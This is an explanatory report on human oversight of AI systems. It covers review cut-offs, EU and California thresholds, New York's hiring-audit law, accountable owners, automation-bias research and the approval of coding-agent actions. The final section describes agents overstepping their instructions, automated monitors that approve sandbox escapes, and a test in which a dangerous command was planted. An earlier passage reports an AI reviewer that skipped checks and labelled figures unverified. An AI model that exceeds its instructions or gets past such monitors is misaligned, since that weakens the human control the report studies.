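| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9%, but did not qualify | 37.6% |

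Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate on their own, so a buyer who compared only accuracy scores would see no reason to prefer either, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more human review. The difference comes mainly from how well each system's confidence predicts its mistakes. By the formula above, about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, against 78% of GPT-5.4's, even though people reviewed fewer of Sonnet 5's answers.

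The result for GLM-5.2 shows why the second half of the data matters. Its cut-off gave an estimated success rate of 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. Across the range of targets that Chatrath and colleagues tried, only 46% of cut-offs would have qualified without the safety margin, against 95% with it. Chance also affects the size of the cut-offs, because a system that reports only a few confidence levels may have to jump from too little review to far too much. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five levels, and a human had to check everything.

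The biggest weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. The 90% in the table is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. Across all the targets in the study, lowering it to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review from 53% to 76%. The assumption also looks generous compared with what the insurer's reviewers achieve. If a third of the cases sent to them are wrong, and they fix 60% of the errors but make 2% of the correct answers wrong, about 85% will be right after review. GPT-5.6-Luna, one system that qualified, needed at least 89% to be right.

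A target of 76% is also lenient, since it allows nearly a quarter of the audits to be wrong. At 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases. When Chatrath and colleagues raised the standard for a successful audit by requiring the system to have followed a sound process as well, the average share of cases needing review across all targets rose from 53% to 70%.

The cost formula is stricter than the 76% target. About 16% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were wrong. At $15 a review and a 60% chance of fixing an error, leaving those answers unreviewed saves money only if an error costs less than about $156. Few errors in a medical audit are likely to cost so little. A reliability target doesn't account for the cost of an error, so whoever sets it should explain why the remaining errors are acceptable. Models newer than these 16 are already in use, and the percentages will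 become outdated sooner than the method.

### Compute and revenue as stand-ins for risk

Nobody can reliably estimate *p* and *L* before a model is trained. Lawmakers therefore use proxies, measurable quantities that tend to rise with the risk. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It places extra duties, including publishing a safety framework, on those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

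One advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows in advance whether a training run will cross it. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would cross the EU's threshold after about 29 days and California's after about 290. The developer has to plan and pay for those days, so it would have difficulty claiming that it crossed the threshold unexpectedly. Developers' own safety policies rely more heavily on tests for dangerous capabilities, which can't be run until there is a model to test. High compute thresholds also leave out most universities and small firms, because training runs of this size are expensive. California also uses a revenue threshold, which spares smaller companies some of the paperwork and can be checked against the accounts that companies already keep.

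Both proxies go out of date. If better training methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that required 8 × 10²⁵ operations when legislators chose the EU figure would need only 10²⁵ three years later. Soon afterwards, developers could build an equally capable model below the threshold. Cheaper chips would also lead developers to train unremarkable models with enough compute to exceed it. The threshold would then cover some models it shouldn't and miss some it should, which is Schauer's complaint about rules in general. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, and that compute doesn't count as training.

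The revenue test has a different gap. A company funded by investors can train a very large model while selling almost nothing, and a company whose sales rise sharply in February doesn't meet the threshold until the following January. California counts the revenue of affiliates, so a developer can't avoid the rule just by moving its sales to a sister company.

The EU's threshold is more flexible. The European Commission can change the figure without a new act of parliament. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, while the developer of a model above it may argue that the model poses no such risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

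### Local Law 144: employers decide whether they are covered

Unlike a threshold based on operations, which a developer can count, the threshold in New York City's Local Law 144 depends on how employers describe their own decisions. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects, or gives high scores to, people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

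The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) defined that phrase to cover three situations: the employer relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output; gives that output more weight than any other single criterion; or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement.

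Two hypothetical employers use the same software. One gives the software's score 50% of the weight, the interview 30% and the CV 20%, so the law applies. The other gives the score and the interview 40% each. Here the score doesn't outweigh every other criterion, so the employer needs no audit unless someone uses the score to overrule other conclusions. Applicants can't see the weights, and recruiters might not follow them. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) noticed within weeks that the definition seemed to let employers skip the audit when they use such tools outside the three situations.

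Companies could try to influence the wording during two rounds of public comment. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition. In a comment published with DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, the hospital group NYU Langone Health asked for healthcare to be exempted entirely, saying it needed data analytics to process the 368,536 applications it had received for 12,796 posts in one year.

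In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) looked for the results about four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time did hardly better, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

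About 95% of the employers had no published audit, but the count can't show how many were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might never have heard of the law, might still be waiting for an auditor or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. When the researchers followed up, 26 employers replied, and 23 of them said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the rule or was never subject to it. Their sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Even a better sample would not have shown who was breaking the law, because only the employer knows whether it is covered.

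Employers also had a reason to decide that Local Law 144 didn't cover them. American regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a warning sign. The law doesn't require a tool to pass that test, but an employer that publishes a poor result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits fell below 80%. However, auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, so the published results may well be the more favorable ones.

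By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had still found only 44 reports, containing 116 audits. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies used software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two figures is suggestive at best.

The state comptroller then audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the auditors' test calls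 to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also lists inconsistent complaint handling and incomplete documentation among the findings. DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

Better enforcement would help with bad audits and lost complaints. It would do less about employers that have decided the law doesn't cover them, because they publish no audits to review and applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. The city could instead apply the law to any software that scores or ranks applicants, which an inspector could check by looking at a recruiter's screen. That would cover some tools that hardly affect the outcome. A milder change would keep the current definition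 but require employers that use such software and consider themselves exempt to file a signed statement naming the tool and how much weight they give its score. DCWP could then check a sample of the exemptions.

DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists the rules the department plans to write or amend by June 2027. For the chapter that contains the hiring rule, it includes changes on hidden fees, tax preparers, subscriptions and funeral costs, but none on hiring tools.

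## Owners: who decides and who answers

An employer in New York City decides for itself whether Local Law 144 covers its hiring software, so the party that must follow the rule also judges its scope. The same overlap can occur inside an organisation. If a caseworker checks benefit letters, can exempt letters from the check and is the only person who reads the log, compliance with the rule depends entirely on her conscience.

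Dividing the work properly takes four roles: an owner, a reviewer, someone who may grant exceptions, and someone who checks afterwards whether everyone complied. Drafters forget the last two more often.

| Role | What this person does | In the benefits department | Should not also be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Sees that staff carry out the rule, and answers for it | Head of benefits payments | The compliance checker |
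| Reviewer | Accepts, changes or rejects each output | A caseworker | The exception-granter or the compliance checker |
| Exception-granter | Permits a recorded departure from the rule for a limited time | Head of benefits payments, or her director | The reviewer or the compliance checker |
| Compliance checker | Tests on a sample whether the others did what the rule requires | An auditor from outside the department | Any of the other three |

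The owner can usually grant exceptions too, because she knows what the rule is for and will answer for the result. This is risky when exceptions help her meet a target. If the council judges the head of benefits payments on the length of her queue, every exception improves her figures, so her director should approve any that lasts longer than a few days.

In a small office, the owner and the reviewer are often the same person. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) proposes a framework for teams that work with AI, and it allows for this. People working alone or in pairs check their own AI outputs against a checklist, teams of three to seven take turns reviewing one another's work, and larger departments appoint someone to lead the checking. A checklist helps a lone reviewer catch slips, but it won't show her that she has misunderstood the rule, so even an office of two needs an outsider to check a sample occasionally.

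Bara also suggests checking the reviewers through outside audits and seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real outputs. He concedes that teams under pressure may drop these practices first. They are easier to drop when the owner pays for them, which is a reason to put the auditor's hours in another department's budget.

Stopping an AI system should require fewer permissions than relaxing a rule. In Bara's framework, any team member can reduce a tool's autonomy immediately and without approval, but raising it takes three to eight work cycles with few errors. Similarly, a caseworker could hold back any letter without approval but would need someone else's signature to send one unchecked.

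### Why a committee makes a poor owner

Suppose the council's AI committee owns the rule on benefit letters and meets on the last Friday of each month. The supplier changes the model on the 3rd, and caseworkers notice wrong figures the same day. Nobody can suspend the system until the committee meets about three weeks later, and by then the system has drafted more than a hundred letters.

An emergency procedure would fix the delay, but each member would still feel only partly responsible. Psychologists use the term "social loafing" for people's tendency to put less effort into a task in a group than alone. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka cites research in which people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. Those tasks are very different from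 running a benefits department, but Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated the banks after the financial crisis, found a similar problem. It concluded in 2013 that top bankers had dodged accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

Naming "the business" as owner is even worse than naming a committee, because a committee at least has a list of members. A committee is still useful for setting a threshold, or for hearing from lawyers and caseworkers before a rule changes, but one member, normally the chair, should own whatever it decides.

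North Carolina's AI Leadership Council released its *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap* on 1 July 2026 (North Carolina Department of Information Technology, *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap*, 2026). The roadmap gives every recommendation at least one owner and a completion date, which makes progress much easier to check. But the owners are organizations, not individuals, and several often share a recommendation. The Department of Information Technology, the Department of Public Safety and the National Guard are all responsible for the plan to keep critical AI systems running in a crisis. The same three and "Local Governments" are responsible for sharing information about AI threats. If either task is late, each organization can blame the others. The state legislature is also listed as an owner, but the council is advisory and can't hold it to a deadline.

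The North Carolina AI Leadership Council recommends that each cabinet agency appoint an AI Liaison, because agencies currently staff their AI oversight committees with leaders who hold several other roles. The liaison would spend at least half their time on oversight and have enough authority to enforce the state's AI standards. But the council set September 2026 for the standards and December 2027 for the liaisons, so agencies could have standards for 15 months before they have a liaison to enforce them.

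Naming an owner and a date also doesn't oblige anyone to act. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine members of the council and compared the roadmap with the state's other AI documents. One member told them, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates." For the state's own AI systems, they found that the roadmap names no statute, budget line, agency rule or contract clause that would give residents a right to challenge a decision.

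### Deputies and handovers

A sole owner will go on holiday, fall ill and eventually leave, so the rule should name a post rather than a person. A separate list should show who holds the post, since when, and who deputises. The deputy needs the owner's system permissions as well as her authority, because someone who is allowed to suspend the system can't do so without a login.

Drafters also have to settle when the deputy takes over. "In the owner's absence" leaves unclear whether an owner who is answering email on holiday counts as absent. Under a clearer rule, the deputy becomes responsible whenever the owner hasn't responded to an urgent case within an hour, and stays responsible until the owner takes the role back in writing.

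A handover to a new owner has to cover whatever is unfinished: exceptions still running, overdue checks, known faults and changes the supplier has announced. It should also explain why the threshold is where it is. Suppose the head of payments excuses letters about unchanged payments from the check until 30 June, but leaves before then. If her successor isn't told, caseworkers will probably still be skipping the check on those letters in July. Both people should sign and date the handover so that nobody can later dispute when responsibility moved.

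### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. As far as is proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to provide competent, trained overseers with authority and support.

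Article 26 doesn't mention time, although "support" could include it. It also places the duty on the deployer as an organisation, without requiring it to name a person who answers for oversight. This gap is specific to deployers, because Article 17 makes providers set out the responsibilities of their managers and staff.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to cover most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that summer postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU product law covers, such as safety components. Annex III systems already on the market by the 2027 date must comply only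 if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them.

The amendments also softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they have to help staff develop that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. Overseers must still have the necessary training.

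Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate, so some of the most likely users could be exempt.

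### Does a second person help?

Skitka's NASA report and journal article *Automation bias and errors* (2000) both describe an experiment that compared people working alone with people working in pairs. The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews, and each crew flew four simulated flights. An automated aid announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Participants knew that the aid could be wrong but that their gauges and map were always right.

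On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure.

A rough calculation suggests that the experiment could have detected a large benefit. Participants followed about 54% of the wrong instructions. If two people judged each instruction independently, both would follow a wrong one only about 29% of the time, making about one and a half fewer errors out of six. Given how much the scores varied, a difference of about three-quarters of an error would have been statistically significant.

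The two students in each pair were hardly independent, though. One pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the same screen and worked through 75 multiplication problems. The result is therefore evidence against relying on two people to watch one display together, but much weaker evidence about two people who check the same match separately, as Article 14(5) requires. A parallel NASA experiment also found automation bias in two-person crews of professional pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

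Deployers should therefore ensure that the two officers check each match "separately", because a second officer who can see that a colleague has already pressed "confirm" has an easy reason to agree. The software could hide the first answer until the second officer has recorded hers. The owner could then look at matches that later proved wrong and count how often the two had disagreed. If they almost never disagreed, the second check is probably adding little.

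Telling people to check didn't help much either. Half of Skitka's participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, which made no significant difference. Training helped, but only when it explained the errors that people tend to make with automation. Participants with this training followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.31 for those told that they must verify and 3.84 for those told that they could. This gives some support to the AI Act's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias. But the training didn't help participants notice events that the aid failed to announce.

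### Does being accountable make people check?

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a separate experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. These participants missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall. Automation bias fell when people had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A manager who holds reviewers accountable only for speed shouldn't expect the same benefit.

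In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, and it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable.

Shah and Bliss (*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 2017) gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

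A researcher was present as an authority figure in both student experiments. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, tested whether accountability works without one. Forty people played a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while the others were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of 11 measures, but not on how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Because the groups were also told different things about data collection, the differences are hard to attribute to accountability.

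This evidence is weak. It comes mostly from short sessions with students, and Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. But it is enough to make one low-effort practice worth trying, in which the owner picks a few decisions at random each week and asks the reviewer to explain them.

### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

British financial regulators have tried personal responsibility on a much larger scale. The Senior Managers Regime, which grew out of the 2013 banking commission, has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. A regulator must approve each person before they take one of a firm's most senior posts. Every senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and banks must also keep a map of how these fit together. When a new senior manager takes over, the firm must take reasonable steps to give them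 the information they need.

If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for the area involved, but only if it can prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but it dropped the idea.

TSB shows how this works for technology. In April 2018 the bank moved its customers to a new IT platform run by a sister company, and the move caused widespread disruption. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), one of the regime's two regulators, later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer. The PRA fined him for not doing enough to satisfy himself that the supplier was ready, not simply because the platform had failed. He had the authority to demand that assurance.

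Evidence on the regime's wider effects is weaker. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But those firms were answering their own regulator, and there was no comparable group of British banks outside the regime. Firms have also complained about the paperwork, and in July 2025 the government consulted on reducing it. The regime shows that thousands of firms can write down who is responsible for what, but it is still unclear whether they make fewer serious mistakes as a result.

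### The moral crumple zone

Naming a caseworker with a queue of letters as responsible could be unfair, because she has none of the staff, budget or access to the board that a senior banker has. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made the general objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). She argued that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the technology and the company behind it, and people blame someone who had little control over what the system did.

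One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island, where a valve had stuck open but the indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Cummings describes how American Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three people. The operators could formally veto each launch, but they had only ten seconds to do so, their displays were confusing and often incorrect, and they had too little training.

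The objection is right about cases like these, and a rule that only names a responsible person would create more of them. The remedy is to give whoever is responsible the authority, information and time that the responsibility requires. FedScoop's opinion piece *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* similarly argues that reviewers in American government agencies may lack what they need to challenge a system, and that somebody must have the power to suspend it.

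Under this condition, if a caseworker has to clear 300 letters by five o'clock and misses errors, the head of payments who set that quota answers for them instead of the caseworker. If the head asked for more staff and her director refused, responsibility moves to the director. This works only if the head can put her request in writing and the director has to reply in writing.

Sometimes the operator and the organisation are both at fault. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. American accident investigators blamed the driver's distraction but also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its drivers. The driver could have watched the road and braked, so some of the blame was fair, but Uber had decided some months earlier to cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which left the driver alone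 with a monotonous task. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

Bara proposes that every AI output have a named human owner, who accepts accountability before the AI starts work. He argues that if a process is accountable instead of a person, no one has enough incentive to keep up the quality of the checks. The owner need not review every output, and for the most autonomous tools may only have to confirm that the monitoring works. Bara has not yet tested the framework in practice.

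Suppose a manager owns 2,000 outputs a week and has five hours to check them, or nine seconds each. She can't reasonably answer for every error, so her job description should make her responsible only for whether someone checked a proper sample and whether she acted on the results.

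## The review itself: what people catch and miss

Reviewers who have time, authority and a sensible quota may still let wrong letters go out. If a caseworker reads a draft to the end and approves it because it reads well and the sum looks plausible, she has learned almost nothing about whether the sum is right. Whoever writes the rule has to decide how she should check the letter, and experiments on people who check machines give some guidance.

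### Green's criticism of human oversight

The best-known argument that rules requiring human oversight fail is Green's (2022) *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on governments' use of algorithms and found three approaches. The weakest restricts only decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, the second requires that an official keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and the strictest requires "meaningful" oversight. All three rest on the assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

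Green thinks most of the evidence contradicts this. Limits on "solely" automated decisions have the same loophole as the states' "sole basis" tests. Giving people discretion to override the algorithm doesn't help much either. London police who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk scores, but frequently to detain people whom the algorithm would have released. No policy that calls for "meaningful" oversight defines it, and the usual ways of providing it may not work. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias persists after training, although Skitka's experiment found that one kind of training reduced it.

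Green's second complaint is that a useless safeguard makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. Green replies that if the court wouldn't allow COMPAS without a judge's oversight, it had little evidence for allowing it with that oversight. Austria's employment service praises its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but answers critics by saying it is only a "second opinion". An agency can then take credit when the algorithm works and blame the caseworker when it doesn't, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

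Green would keep human reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public review and approval before using it.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider the evidence mixed. Operators have caught automated errors in some studies, and Green himself mentions a child-welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's mistakes. They think oversight works if the person has the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the case, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. A caseworker has probably lost control of her attention by her three-hundredth letter of the day.

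This is more a definition than a finding, and Green could accept it while doubting that many offices meet all four conditions. But much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer has no correct answer to look up. A benefit letter is different because the right figure is usually in the file. The evidence on facial recognition is harder to set aside, since an officer can compare two faces. Green's demand for evidence before adoption therefore seems right for the council too, though the council is more likely than a court to be able to produce it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) warns that such testing is difficult because legal criteria for oversight are hard to translate into measurable terms.

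### Experts who have seen the AI's answer

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how an AI's answer affects experienced reviewers. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years in the field, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task while being shown an AI system's estimates. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit.

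When the experts used the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the limit. Everyone did the AI round second, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

One common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI moved an expert's estimate across that threshold. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been on the correct side without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

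The 7% probably understates how persuasive a wrong answer is, because the 560 include the cases where the AI was right. But experts also sometimes change sides when they estimate the same image twice without any AI, and the study had no group that did this for comparison.

The experts' final answers lay roughly midway between their own first estimate and the AI's. In a statistical model, their own estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Without the model's constant term, an expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would settle at about 29%, on the other side of the sequencing threshold. This pull towards a number one has just seen is called anchoring. Averaging two independent opinions is often sensible, but the experts moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was poor, though less strongly.

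With a limit of ten seconds per image, the weights shifted to 0.50 and 0.48. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the limit, but with it the answers in those cases were further from the truth, by 28 points on average instead of 19.

Wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors, even those trained to use AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All of them had taken a course on using AI. Half received sound advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. The doctors given flawed advice scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. No group worked without AI, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

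*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) restates two other trials, which suggest that the effect depends on what people do with the time the AI frees. In one, physicians with AI assistance took about two minutes longer per case and reasoned better, scoring 6.5% higher. In the other, management consultants worked on a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI averaged 38 minutes, and 84.5% got it right. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting averaged 26 minutes, and 60% got it right.

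### Why better AI makes review harder

Reviewers also miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and know it best from visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find.

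Professionals also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped cancer cases into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of them. When half of the images in a session showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Suppose the same percentages held for benefit letters, though nobody has shown that they do. If the AI gets 10% of letters wrong, a batch of 1,000 contains 100 errors, and reviewers catch 84 and miss 16. If a better model gets only 1% wrong, they catch seven of the 10 errors and miss three. Claimants are better off with the better model, but the department now pays for 1,000 checks to stop seven errors instead of 84. A manager who sees so few corrections will be tempted to cut the time for each check, and the reviewers will have less reason to use the time they have.

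Lijo works out how long a perfectly rational reviewer should keep checking. In his model, the chance of finding an existing error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time to find one. A missed error leads to *c* minutes of work later, while a caught error takes *R* minutes to repair. The reviewer should continue until the share of outputs with an undetected error falls to *κ*/(*c* − *R*). With *κ* at 5 minutes, *c* at 600 and *R* at 10, that share is 0.85%.

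The AI's error rate doesn't appear in that expression, so as long as checking is worthwhile, a more accurate AI shortens the review without reducing the errors that get through. With the same figures, the reviewer should spend about 18 minutes per output if the AI is wrong 30% of the time and about 6 minutes if it is wrong 3% of the time. A reviewer who believes the rate is 3% when it is 30% will stop after 6 minutes and let through 8.5%, ten times as many errors as she should.

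Lijo tested this prediction using AI models as reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures from company filings, and could look up one line of a filing at a time. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each error that reached the client as ten hours lost. In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo gave the model the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the briefs and let a wrong figure through in nine of the 40 (22.5%).

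A warning hardly helped. In another 40 reviews, Lijo again gave the rate as 3% but told the model to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of these, the model labeled the figure unverified but didn't check anything.

A model following the prices in its instructions is weak evidence of how a tired caseworker would behave. But the consultants in the earlier trial were also faster and more often wrong, and a supplier's brochure could mislead people in the same way. The council should therefore not give its reviewers a claim such as "99% accurate" unless it has measured the figure on its own letters.

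### Approving what AI agents do

The largest test of human approval so far comes from AI agents that write software. Tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can run commands on a developer's computer and may ask for permission first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

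Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which an AI model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

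Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where a disaster would have had no consequences for them. Developers may take more care with their own files. Low stakes are less likely to explain the decline over a session, since the testers had just as little at stake at the beginning.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those users must have changed their minds rather than spotted a danger, but a plan at least gives them something to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most requests in commercial tools show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.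 Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports that paper examined. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do.

People who are careful about one kind of review can be careless about another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully read most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't. Knowing the risk evidently isn't enough to make people check closely, although the reason may be that heavy users both hear of more incidents and approve more requests.

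Experienced users of Claude Code seem to supervise it as it works instead of approving each action first. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that they let it run without asking in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

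The companies have responded by moving most approvals from people to software. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have used the automated check by default, and the tool goes back to asking the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar arrangement, in which Codex acts freely inside a sandbox (a restricted part of the computer) and an automatic reviewer can decide on requests to go beyond it. The reviewer approved 99.1% of these requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic from March 2026.

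These checks are also fallible. An earlier version of Anthropic's check let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on.

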